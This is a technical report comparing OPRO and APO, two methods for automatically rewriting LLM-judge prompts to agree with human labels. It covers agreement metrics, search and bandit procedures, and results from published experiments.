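# Automatic prompt optimisation for LLM judges: OPRO, APO and TextGrad compared

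## What an LLM judge is and what tuning its prompt means

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that classifies, scores or compares texts by following written instructions, called the judge prompt. The texts are usually another language model's output. Companies and researchers use judges where human raters would be too slow or too expensive, and they check a judge by comparing its answers with human labels for the same texts. If the two disagree too often, somebody has to rewrite the prompt. Automatic prompt optimisation gives that job to a second language model, the optimiser model, and tests each rewrite against human labels. OPRO, APO and TextGrad are three procedures for doing this. OPRO shows the optimiser model earlier prompts with their scores, APO has it criticise the current prompt's errors, and TextGrad uses written feedback on the judge's answers to produce feedback on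 its prompt.

The abbreviation APO has two meanings. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) uses it for one method, which other researchers also call ProTeGi. *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the whole field of automatic prompt optimisation, and *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for both. In this report, APO means only the method of Pryzant and colleagues.

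### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives its prompt together with an item to judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of item: a single text, a text with a reference answer, and a pair of texts to compare. The judge returns a verdict from a small fixed set, which may be a class (pass or fail), a score (say 1 to 5) or a preference (A or B). Many judges also write an explanation before the verdict. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu et al., 2025) treats that explanation as an optional part of the output, and only the verdict is compared with human labels.

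In an invented example, a shop checks its customer-service replies with a judge whose prompt is "Pass the reply if it is helpful to the customer; otherwise fail it." Human raters labelled 100 replies and passed 60. The judge wrongly passes 22 polite replies that answer nothing and wrongly fails 8 terse replies that are correct.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans pass | 52 | 8 | 60 |
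| Humans fail | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

### Why the answers depend on the prompt

The shop's judge makes mistakes because the word "helpful" does not convey the raters' rule that a reply must answer the question, whatever its tone. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, met the same problem repeatedly when they replaced the predictors of 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer to a question. Jev scored below the paper's own method on 34 of 46 test sets. They attributed 18 of these shortfalls mainly to an annotation convention that the label's name does not state. In one hate-speech dataset, for instance, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting in-group supremacy and hate groups. The label belonged to 150 test posts, and Jev gave it to 85.

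The obvious repair is therefore to write the missing rule into the prompt, and sometimes this works very well. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) had small open models rate the toxicity of chatbot replies from 1 to 5, first with a short rubric and then with the full guideline that the human annotators had used. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha rose from −0.398 to 0.757 for Qwen 3.5 9B and from −0.539 to 0.644 for Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the reason for Llama's low starting score was that it had been using the scale backwards. Reversing its scores brought alpha to 0.391. On two other dimensions, bias and personalisation, the full guideline helped some models and hurt others. Šuppa and Kopčan found that adding sentences that state the conventions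 raised Jev's score by only 2.5 points, while fully optimised questions raised it by 14.4, so most of the gain came from something other than the stated conventions.

A judge's verdicts can also change when its prompt is reworded without adding information. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same items under pairs of equivalent instructions, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". After subtracting the disagreement that occurs even when an identical prompt is repeated, they found that rewording lowered agreement by 0.057 on factuality and by 0.181 on the coherence of summaries, which the judges scored from 1 to 5. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that an equivalent template reversed the majority preference in 5 of 20 cases, and concludes that the judge is "the model-prompt pair", not the model alone. Consistent with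 this, Verga and colleagues had earlier found that changes to the prompt moved GPT-4's agreement with humans on one question-answering dataset from a kappa of 0.518 to 0.725 (kappa is defined below). The best variant told the model not to overthink, but the same instruction made GPT-3.5 a much worse judge.

There is evidence on the other side. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared 60 judge designs on the task of deciding whether an answer matches a verified solution. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and changing the level of detail in the prompt moved it by only 0.4 percentage points on average. The choice of model mattered more. Their accuracy figures probably understate the prompt's influence, since for 553 of the 600 items they took the correct verdict from the judges' own near-unanimous vote. And the prompt did change the kind of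 error. Leniency, the share of a judge's errors that are wrong passes, fell from 81.3% with a minimal prompt to 52.4% with a long one. (The shop's judge has a leniency of 22/30, or 73%.)

The size of the effect also depends on the models involved. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging how AI agents call software tools, replacing a structured rubric with a single sentence lowered one judge's alignment with the correct labels by 4.8 to 6.5 points when it judged one model's output. The effect did not carry over uniformly to a second pairing of judge and model. Prompt tuning helps most where the criterion is subjective or partly unwritten, and a modern judge may gain little from it where a reference answer determines the correct verdict.

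### Why people tune the prompt instead of the model

The main alternative is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on labelled examples. Many teams cannot do this because they reach their judge only through a provider's interface. Ramnath and colleagues list among the attractions of prompt optimisation that it needs no access to the weights and that a person can read the result. Pan and colleagues add that fine-tuning is costly and needs repeating for each new task. The repetition matters because a fixed judge loses agreement with human raters as the stream of cases changes. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) calls this judge drift.

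Fine-tuned judges also tend to do worse on tasks unlike those they were trained on. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on answers from older, weaker models did worse on answers from newer, stronger ones. Judges also did worse on questions absent from their training. The earlier *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reported large drops in performance when judges trained for one format, such as comparing pairs, had to work in another, such as grading single answers.

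Fine-tuning is often more accurate, though. Šuppa and Kopčan gave both approaches the same 500 training labels and measured how far they closed the gap between the untuned Jev and each paper's own method. Optimised questions with some statistical calibration closed a median of 72% of the gap, while fine-tuning an open model of 27 billion parameters closed 97%. The 72% overstates what ordinary prompt tuning achieves, because their search also fitted a small regression to the answers. An off-the-shelf run of GEPA, a 2025 optimiser that rewrites prompts by reflecting on records of the model's behaviour, closed about half as much.

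Fine-tuning may lose its advantage when labels are few. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), fine-tuning led on three of four judges with the full training data, but with 256 labels per source it did worse on all four than a much lighter method. The lighter method kept the judge's assessments of individual attributes fixed and refitted only their weights. This was not prompt tuning, so the result supports only the general point that a few hundred labels are little evidence on which to change a whole model.

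Soft-prompt tuning lies between fine-tuning and rewriting the prompt. Janusko and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and learned 32 numerical vectors to place in front of the text. This improved agreement, but it used 9,615 training examples and needed access to the model's internals, and people can't read the vectors as instructions. Fine-tuning is worth trying for a team with thousands of labels, its own hardware and a stable task. Rewriting the prompt suits a team with a few hundred labels, a rented model and criteria that may change next month.

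### The objective and the loop

Write $f(x; p)$ for the judge's output on item $x$ under prompt $p$, and $y$ for the human label. The model inside $f$ stays fixed. Tuning the prompt means looking for

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p}\; M\big(f(x_1;p),\dots,f(x_n;p);\; y_1,\dots,y_n\big)$$

where $M$ is some measure of agreement over $n$ labelled items. The difficulty is that $p$ is a piece of text. There are far too many possible texts to try them all, and one cannot differentiate agreement with respect to an English sentence, so every optimiser settles for a guided search.

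All three methods follow the same outline, and Ramnath and colleagues use a similar one for the field as a whole. The search starts with a prompt, such as the shop's one-line instruction. The judge labels a batch of items, and the program compares its answers with the human labels. The optimiser model then receives a record of how the prompt did, such as a score or an error set containing a few of the wrongly judged replies, and proposes one or more new prompts. For the shop it might suggest "Pass the reply only if it answers the customer's question; ignore tone and length." The program scores the proposals, keeps the best and starts the next round. It stops after a set number of rounds or when the scores no longer improve.

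The labelled examples are split into three sets. The optimiser model learns from the judge's errors on the training set. The validation set is used to choose which candidate prompt to keep, and the test set is used once, after all choices are final, to measure the chosen prompt. If an optimiser tries forty prompts and keeps the one that scores highest on the validation set, that score partly reflects skill and partly a lucky match with those examples. Testing the prompt on fresh examples is the only way to estimate how much was luck. The same problem arises more directly when a prompt quotes or paraphrases its training errors, because it then contains material from the examples it is scored on in training.

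In practice the sets are often small. Pryzant and colleagues sampled 50 development (validation) examples and 150 test examples for each task. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a working judge that its developers tuned on 20 labelled samples by adding worked examples to the prompt. On 10 more samples, mean alignment with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but 10 samples are too few to show whether a gain of that size would recur on other data.

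### Measuring agreement

Accuracy is the share of items on which judge and humans give the same label:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,[f(x_i;p) = y_i]$$

The shop's judge matches the humans on 52 + 18 = 70 of the 100 replies, so its accuracy is 0.70. That is only 0.10 better than a judge that passes every reply, which would be right about all 60 good replies and have an accuracy of 0.60.

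Macro-F1 exposes such a judge by treating each class separately. For a class $c$, let $TP_c$ be the items that judge and humans both put in $c$, $FP_c$ those that only the judge puts there, and $FN_c$ those that only the humans put there. With $K$ classes,

$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{macro-}F1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} F1_c$$

The shop's judge has an F1 score of 104/134 = 0.78 on "pass" and 36/66 = 0.55 on "fail", which average to a macro-F1 of about 0.66. A judge that passed everything would score 0.75 on "pass" and 0 on "fail", for a macro-F1 of 0.375.

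Cohen's kappa instead subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.70. The chance agreement $p_e$ depends on how often each side uses each label. It is 0.74 × 0.60 for joint passes plus 0.26 × 0.40 for joint fails, or 0.548. Kappa is then 0.152/0.452, about 0.34. For the judge that passes everything, chance agreement equals observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

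The choice of measure matters because the optimiser searches for prompts that score well on it. Suppose a rewritten prompt wrongly passes 30 replies and wrongly fails none. Accuracy is still 0.70, so a search guided by accuracy would rank the two prompts equally. But macro-F1 has dropped to 0.60 and kappa to 0.29, since the judge now catches only 10 of the 40 bad replies.

When a judge scores on a scale, the measure of agreement should reflect how far its scores are from the human ones. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance, so giving a 1 where humans gave a 5 counts sixteen times as heavily as giving a 4. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, in points on the scale, and lower is better. Kleinkop and colleagues use it because their target is the average of three human ratings, which need not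 be a whole number. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also report the average signed error, which shows whether a judge rates too high or too low overall. Mean absolute error does not correct for chance agreement. When human scores cluster around 2 and 3, a judge that always answers 3 will have a small error even though it cannot tell a good reply from a bad one.

All these measures treat the human label as correct, but human raters disagree with one another. In the validation of *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, the judge and humans agreed on 86.7% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.71. Pairs of humans agreed on 88.9%, with a kappa of 0.76, which leaves an optimiser very little to improve. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks that merge several ratings into a single label. In one set of software commit messages (short notes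 describing a code change), the six raters' scores were at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4 for nearly half the items. The paper recommends comparing the judge with a human rater whose scores are held out of the merged label. An optimiser doesn't have this comparison unless someone supplies it, and it will treat a mismatch on a disputed item like any other error to correct.

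## OPRO: proposing prompts from a list of scored attempts

OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) is the simplest of the three optimisers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* as a general search method. It shows a language model the best solutions so far with their scores, asks for a better one, scores the answer and repeats. They tried it on fitting straight lines and planning short routes before turning to prompts, their main application. For an LLM judge, each solution is a judge prompt, and its score is its agreement with human labels.

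### One round, step by step

Each round starts with the meta-prompt, the text that the optimiser model receives. It contains a description of the job, a few examples of the task, and a list of earlier prompts with their scores. The examples give the input and the correct answer but not the judge's answer. The list runs from the lowest score to the highest, so the best prompt comes last.

The program sends this meta-prompt to the optimiser model eight times at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature sets how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0 all eight calls would return much the same prompt. The judge then uses each candidate prompt to label a fixed set of training examples at temperature 0, and the program records the accuracy. The program adds all eight candidates to the history, but the next meta-prompt shows only the 20 best prompts so far.

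```
history = [(starting prompt, its score)]
repeat for up to 200 rounds:
    shown    = the 20 best prompts in history, lowest score first
    examples = 3 random labelled items from the training set
    meta     = job description + shown + examples
    candidates = 8 replies of the optimiser model to meta (temperature 1.0)
    for each candidate:
        score = accuracy of the judge with this candidate
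                on the fixed training sample (temperature 0)
        add (candidate, score) to history
return the prompt with the highest score
```

These are the paper's default settings. Yang and colleagues scored candidate prompts on 3.5% of the training problems in one benchmark (about 260 problems) and on 20% of the examples in another (at most 50 per task). They also varied the main settings one at a time on two tasks, repeating each run three times.

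| Setting | Default | Effect of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the list | Best prompt last | Best first or random order: slower progress, lower final accuracy |
| Scores | Whole numbers | Hiding the scores: worse candidates |
| Labelled examples | 3 | None: clearly worse; 10: no reliable gain |
| Candidates per round | 8 | 1, 2, 4 or 16: worse overall for the same total number of candidates |
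| Temperature | 1.0 | 0 or 0.5: the same prompt for tens of rounds; 1.5 or 2.0: candidates that ignore the list |

*Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) reports that OPRO by default rejects candidate prompts longer than 500 characters, and raised the limit to 5,000 for its own comparison. The default can be too low for a judge prompt, because a scoring rubric alone can easily exceed 500 characters. Prompts can also grow too quickly. When OPRO started with an empty list in *Prompt Smart, Pay Less* (2025), it produced long prompts from the outset, and these led to still longer ones until about the sixth round. Starting instead with paraphrases of a simple prompt gave similar performance at lower cost.

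### One round on the shop's judge

Suppose the shop starts the list with its current prompt, which scores 70, and an older one, which scores 64. An invented meta-prompt, shortened to one example, might read:

```
Write an instruction for a judge that passes or fails customer-service replies.

Earlier instructions, with scores from 0 to 100:
  64  Say whether this is a good reply.
  70  Pass the reply if it is helpful to the customer; otherwise fail it.

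Example of the task:
  <your instruction>
  Question: "Can I return opened headphones?"  Reply: "Yes, within 30 days."
  Correct verdict: pass

Write a new instruction that differs from these and scores higher.
```

Here are two of the eight candidates, with the mistakes the judge makes under each:

| Prompt | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 22 | 8 | 70 |
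| A: "Be strict. Pass only replies that are clearly helpful." | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| B: "Pass the reply if it gives the customer the information they asked for; otherwise fail it." | 12 | 6 | 82 |

Only the prompts and the last column go into the next meta-prompt. Candidate B will be at the end of the list, and the next eight candidates will probably resemble it.

### What a single score leaves out

The shop's judge is too lenient with polite replies and too harsh with terse ones. Candidate A, which is stricter, removed 12 wrong passes but added 12 wrong fails, so its score stayed at 70. The only result the optimiser model receives is the score, which hides both effects. The remedy is to change what counts as helpful, but the optimiser model has to infer this from the wording of the prompts that scored well or from the few examples it receives. Scoring by macro-F1 would separate the two prompts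 slightly (66 against 70), but it would not show why they differ.

Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, illustrate the problem with a cup of coffee. "Too hot" identifies both the fault and the direction of the change needed, "the temperature is not quite right" identifies only the fault, and a mark out of ten identifies neither. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to minimise four mathematical functions in ten steps, including one on which OPRO had got stuck. Given only past scores, GPT-4 could move towards the minimum, but GPT-3.5 often failed to find it. Both did better when given the slope. The experiment is a clean test of the idea, though a slope is more exact than advice about a prompt can be.

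More detailed scores can help even when the optimiser isn't shown any errors. *optimize_anything* (2026) describes a more recent optimiser that tuned a prompt for analysing facility-support requests. It needed about 600 trial runs to reach 0.80 on the validation set when given only the total score, but 100 when given a separate score for each aspect of the task. Its final test score was also higher with the separate scores, at 86.3 instead of 82.5. Similarly, the shop could list the number of wrong passes and wrong fails beside each prompt in OPRO's meta-prompt. This small change would make candidate A's trade-off visible.

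Showing the optimiser model the errors themselves is less certain to help. Yang and colleagues replaced the random examples with ones that earlier prompts had got wrong, and the results were similar. They concluded that the model could not work out the cause from the error cases alone. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested methods that rely on feedback about individual answers. They put wrong reference answers into that feedback, and accuracy on three reasoning datasets did not fall significantly. They attribute this to the optimised prompts mostly improving the general approach and the format of the answers, and rarely drawing on any particular question. Correct labels may matter more for a judge, because they may be the only evidence of the raters' unwritten rule.

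### The original experiments

The 2023 experiments tested OPRO on reasoning tasks, not judging tasks. Two Google models, PaLM 2-L and text-bison, answered the questions. These and other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote the prompts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% with the prompt "Let's think step by step" and 80.2% with OPRO's best prompt, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Text-bison scored 64.4% with "Let's think step by step" and between 62.7% and 68.5% with OPRO's prompts, depending on which model wrote them.

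Some of that gain could be luck, because PaLM 2-L was extremely sensitive to wording. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, while "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4%. But the "deep breath" prompt also beat the standard phrase by nearly ten points on each of two other sets of maths problems, so it wasn't merely fitted to GSM8K.

The list of scored attempts seems to matter. Yang and colleagues asked for 50 prompts at once, giving the model only the starting prompt and its score, and none of them beat the starting prompt, which scored 60.8% on the test set. By its fifth round, after about 40 candidates, OPRO had found a prompt that scored 76.3%. Its progress then slowed. In the main GSM8K run, training accuracy rose from 60.5% to 78.2% in the first six rounds, and the "deep breath" prompt, which scored 80.2%, did not appear until round 107.

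On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, OPRO's prompts beat the standard phrase by more than five points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison. The paper's largest gains, of over 50 points, are due in large part to a poor baseline. On one task, deciding what a pronoun refers to, text-bison scored 72.0% with OPRO's prompt, 65.2% with no instruction and 5.6% with the standard phrase.

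OPRO did not set aside a validation set by default, and training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points above test accuracy. Yang and colleagues argued that this does little harm if all candidates overfit to a similar extent, because their ranking stays the same. In two runs with held-out validation examples, validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy. But in their results for a task about people swapping coloured balls, the winning prompt for PaLM 2-L began "Claire has the blue ball, Gertrude has the black ball", which can be true of only some puzzles. Compared with no instruction, this prompt raised training accuracy from 14% to 32% but lowered test accuracy from 23.5% to 16.5%. Anyone tuning a judge with OPRO should therefore add a validation set.

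### Can a small model write the prompts?

Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, repeated the GSM8K experiment with smaller open models. The same kind of model wrote the prompts and solved the problems, over 100 rounds. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model in both roles | "Let's think step by step" | OPRO |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2 7B | 24.3 | 29.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 32.1 |
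| LLaMa-2 13B | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| LLaMa-2 70B | 39.4 | 28.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3 | 76.9 |

The paper concluded that small models cannot do the optimiser's job, but the table only partly supports this. The smallest model gained from OPRO, while the largest LLaMa lost the most, with the baffling prompt "The correlation is present". Each model also solved the problems itself, so a weak result may reflect poor maths as well as poor prompt writing. There is clearer evidence that the wording of the meta-prompt matters. With LLaMa-2 13B, four wordings of its instructions led to final accuracies between 10.4% and 31.2%.

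All of these models are now old, and current small models are much stronger, so the result is weak evidence about whether a small model could run OPRO today. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) compared 15 models on eight tasks using a related kind of search, in which the model repeatedly modifies the best solutions found so far. The good optimisers gradually narrowed their search to solutions similar to the high-scoring ones, while the weaker ones kept moving between very different ideas. Someone trying a cheap optimiser model in OPRO could check whether, after several rounds, its new candidates resemble the high-scoring prompts at the end of the list.

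### Is it still slow with recent models?

OPRO can produce real gains with newer models. In *No Loss, No Gain*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran OPRO as a baseline for their own method, using 20 rounds of 15 candidates, with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writing the prompts and DeepSeek-V3 answering. Average accuracy on five BIG-Bench Hard tasks rose from 77.5% to 85.5%, compared with 88.1% for APO. With GPT-4.1 answering, OPRO reached 82.8% and APO 89.1%. On a question-classification task, OPRO improved more gradually than methods that analyse errors, and then levelled off.

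In one run they recorded, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The starting prompt scored 89.3%, the best prompt of round 4 scored 91.1%, and the best of round 20 was back at 89.3%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 56 examples, in which case the whole gain was one extra correct answer. From round 4 onwards, the prompts mostly reworded the same three-way test ("definitively confirms", "explicitly stated", "logically inescapable") without adding a new rule.

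Pan and colleagues also saw slower or fluctuating progress when they used OPRO to tune image judges, with GPT-o3 as the optimiser model. However, they set the temperature to 0 for every call, and Yang and colleagues had found that OPRO got stuck on one prompt for tens of rounds at that setting. Pan and colleagues ran OPRO for at most five rounds, and *ORPP* (2025), which used it as a baseline, allowed ten. Both limits are far below the original 200, so these runs might have missed a late improvement like the one in round 107, but that improvement was worth only two points.

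## APO: criticising errors and searching with a beam

OPRO's optimiser model receives the score of the shop's prompt but not the replies that the judge assessed wrongly. APO gives the optimiser some of those replies and has it criticise the prompt before writing a better one. Pryzant and colleagues call each criticism a "gradient", because in ordinary machine learning a gradient shows which way to change a model's parameters. Tests by Melcer and colleagues did not support the analogy, but the procedure does not depend on it. APO also searches differently from OPRO. It develops several prompts in parallel and uses more of its judge calls on the candidates that look promising.

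### One round, step by step

The judge first uses the current prompt to label a minibatch, a random sample of 64 training examples. The program picks a group of four wrong verdicts, sends them to the optimiser model with the current prompt, and requests four reasons why the prompt could have led to these errors. For each reason, it sends the optimiser model a separate request containing the reason, the prompt and the same four errors, and the model rewrites the prompt to fix that fault. Finally, the program requests two paraphrases of each rewrite, so one group of errors produces four rewrites and eight paraphrases.

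The program includes paraphrases because a judge can respond differently to two wordings of the same rule. To limit how many prompts it has to evaluate, it keeps only eight of the new prompts, picked at random, for each prompt it started from. About two thirds of the candidates are therefore paraphrases.

Beam search keeps the best few candidates (the "beam") and develops each of them in the next round, whereas a greedy search would keep only the best one. This makes the search less likely to get stuck on a prompt that scores well now but is hard to improve. APO keeps four prompts, so from the second round onwards it chooses the best four of 32 candidates.

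```
beam = [starting prompt]
repeat for 6 rounds:
    pool = []
    for each prompt in beam:
        judge 64 random training examples (temperature 0)
        new = []
        for each group of 4 wrong verdicts:
            ask the optimiser model for 4 criticisms (temperature 1.0)
            for each criticism:
                ask for 1 rewrite of the prompt
                ask for 2 paraphrases of the rewrite
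                add all 3 to new
        add 8 random members of new to pool
    beam = the 4 prompts in pool that the bandit scores highest
return the prompt in beam with the highest score
```

Pryzant and colleagues used these settings without tuning them. In the published pseudocode, only the new prompts enter the pool, so a round can replace a good prompt with four worse ones. When implementing APO, it is better to let the old prompts compete as well.

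### Deciding how many examples each candidate gets

OPRO scores every candidate on the same fixed sample. With 32 candidates in a round, this would use many judge calls on clearly poor prompts. Pryzant and colleagues instead treat the choice of candidates as a bandit problem, in which a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts has to decide which to play next. Each candidate prompt is a machine, and judging a few random examples with it is one play.

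The best-known rule for this problem is the upper confidence bound (UCB). At step $t$, the program tests whichever prompt $p$ has the highest value of

$$Q_t(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(p)}}$$

where $Q_t(p)$ is the prompt's average score so far, $N_t(p)$ is the number of examples behind that average, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as a prompt gets more examples. Untested prompts go first. When the steps run out, the program keeps the four prompts with the highest averages.

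Suppose that at step 20 one candidate averages 0.80 over 20 examples and another averages 0.70 over 10. With $c = 2$, the paper's value, the first comes to 0.80 + 0.77 = 1.57 and the second to 0.70 + 1.09 = 1.79. The program tests the second one next, because its lower average could easily be bad luck. (The paper's printed rule for updating $Q$ adds each new score divided by $N$, which does not produce an average. An implementation should compute the average directly.)

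Pryzant and colleagues expected another rule, successive rejects, to do better than UCB. It tests all the surviving candidates equally, drops the worst one and repeats. In theory, it is better suited to finding the best candidate, whereas UCB is designed to lose as little reward as possible during the search. They compared the two rules with two variants and with an even split of the examples among candidates. The table gives F1 scores on two of their tasks, with an average of 25 or 50 examples per candidate.

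| Rule | Jailbreak, 25 | Jailbreak, 50 | Liar, 25 | Liar, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| UCB | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| UCB-E (explores more) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Successive rejects | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Successive halving (drops half each time) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

UCB with 25 examples per candidate beat the even split with 50. But these scores are averages of only three runs, and successive halving got worse with more examples, which suggests that differences of two points are noise. UCB's lead is also surprisingly large, given that a $c$ of 2 splits the examples fairly evenly too. The formula implies that if the best prompt has had 50 examples at step 150, a prompt that scores 0.10 lower has had about 37.

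The bandit scores candidates on different random examples, so a prompt can win because its examples were easier. A team with only a few candidates and a small validation set can score every candidate on all of the examples, which is fairer.

A full run needs many judge calls either way. With the settings above and 12 to 50 examples per candidate, the range in the paper's main experiment, six rounds need roughly 3,400 to 9,700 calls. The program also evaluates the surviving prompts in full after each round. Pryzant and colleagues report that API rate limits could make a run take more than an hour even with a small budget.

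### One round on the shop's judge

Suppose the first error set happens to contain four wrong passes. The request for criticisms might then read as follows, shortened to one example:

```
My judge's current instruction is:
  Pass the reply if it is helpful to the customer; otherwise fail it.

It judged these replies wrongly:
  Question: "Where is my parcel?"
  Reply: "Thank you for getting in touch! We're so sorry for the worry."
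  Correct verdict: fail    Judge's verdict: pass

Give 4 reasons why the instruction could have led to these mistakes.
```

One of the four reasons might be "The instruction does not require any concrete information, so warm but empty replies pass." The optimiser model uses this reason to write candidate C: "Pass the reply only if it gives concrete information, such as a date, a price or a step to take; otherwise fail it."

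| Prompt | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 22 | 8 | 70 |
| C | 6 | 17 | 77 |

Candidate C catches 16 of the polite replies that answer nothing. But it also fails nine more good replies, such as "Yes, you can" in answer to "Can I return opened headphones?" The raters passed that reply because it answers the question, even though it contains no date, price or step.

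The optimiser model had no warning of this in the request, because it received only wrong passes and APO never shows it the replies that the judge got right. One-sided samples are common when most errors are of one kind. If the program draws four of the shop's 30 errors at random, all four will be wrong passes 27% of the time.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RubricWorld*, describe the same problem in grading. Raising the requirements for a score of 4 correctly lowers the scores of some overrated answers, but it also lowers the scores of some that deserve a 4. They therefore measure each edit's correction rate, the share of wrong verdicts it fixes, and its degradation rate, the share of right verdicts it makes wrong. Candidate C fixes 16 of 30 wrong verdicts (53%) and makes 9 of 70 right ones wrong (13%). APO ranks candidates by a single overall score, so it would prefer C, with a net gain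 of seven verdicts, to a prompt that fixed six and made none wrong.

A rule's effect also depends on the rest of the prompt. In an illustration by Pu and colleagues, an edit corrected 41 answers and spoiled 10 when added to one version of a rubric, but corrected 7 and spoiled 23 when added to another version with similar accuracy. A rule that helped one prompt in the beam therefore needs testing again before anyone copies it into another. Pu and colleagues also give their optimiser model some correctly graded answers alongside the errors, to show which grades a new rule should not change. The shop could do the same in APO by adding a few terse replies that the judge rightly passed.

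### The original experiments

In 2023, Pryzant and colleagues tested APO on four yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with a January 2023 version of GPT-3.5. These tasks resemble judging more closely than OPRO's maths problems do, since the model reads a text and is scored on its agreement with existing labels. The starting prompts were also realistic, because machine-learning engineers wrote them in one quick pass. One was "Is this tweet sarcastic?" APO needed more labels than the 50 development examples per task, because a single minibatch contained 64.

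On average, APO's F1 score was 15.3% higher than the starting prompt's, and the abstract reports a gain of up to 31%. APO's score was only 3.9% higher than that of a search that tried the same number of new prompts but generated them only by paraphrasing. By these figures, about a quarter of APO's gain came from criticising errors, and the rest came from trying many wordings and keeping the best.

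The F1 scores are somewhat too high because each is the best test score among the four prompts in the final beam, so the test set was used to choose the prompt. With 150 test examples, the measured accuracy of a prompt that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 3 points. If four such prompts made independent errors, the best score would overstate accuracy by about 3 points on average. Prompts from the same beam share many errors, so the real inflation is probably smaller.

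An appendix contains a better-controlled comparison, with 12 runs per method and accuracy figures for the top-ranked prompts. This comparison allowed only six examples per candidate in the search.

| Task | Labelled examples in the dataset | Paraphrasing only | APO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to jailbreak an AI system | 452 | 76% | 81% |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 997 | 94% | 95% |
| False statements (Liar) | 4,000 | 62% | 64% |
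| Sarcastic Arabic tweets | 10,000 | 86% | 87% |

The standard errors are all below one point, so the five-point gain on jailbreaks is probably real. The jailbreak task was also the least familiar, since the researchers had created it themselves. On the other three tasks, the criticisms added only one or two points.

The beam also seems to have helped. Keeping one prompt per round instead of four, with the same total number of calls, lowered F1 from 0.85 to 0.82 on jailbreaks, from 0.67 to 0.63 on false statements and from 0.88 to 0.85 on sarcasm. Performance on all four tasks peaked after about three rounds.

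Some of the criticisms were poor. In one jailbreak example, a user asked for common child-grooming techniques "for my school project", and the model failed to flag the request. The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreak attacks. The rewrite told the model to detect messages about child grooming, which is a different task. APO relies on the selection step to discard such prompts, which works only if the scoring examples include enough ordinary jailbreaks for these prompts to score poorly.

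### Reduced versions under the same name

Later papers often keep APO's criticise-and-rewrite step but drop the beam, the bandit or both, so a score for "APO" or "ProTeGi" in a results table may come from a much simpler method. Some papers keep the full search. For example, the baseline in *Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2026) ran for six rounds with minibatches of 64 and used a bandit to keep four prompts.

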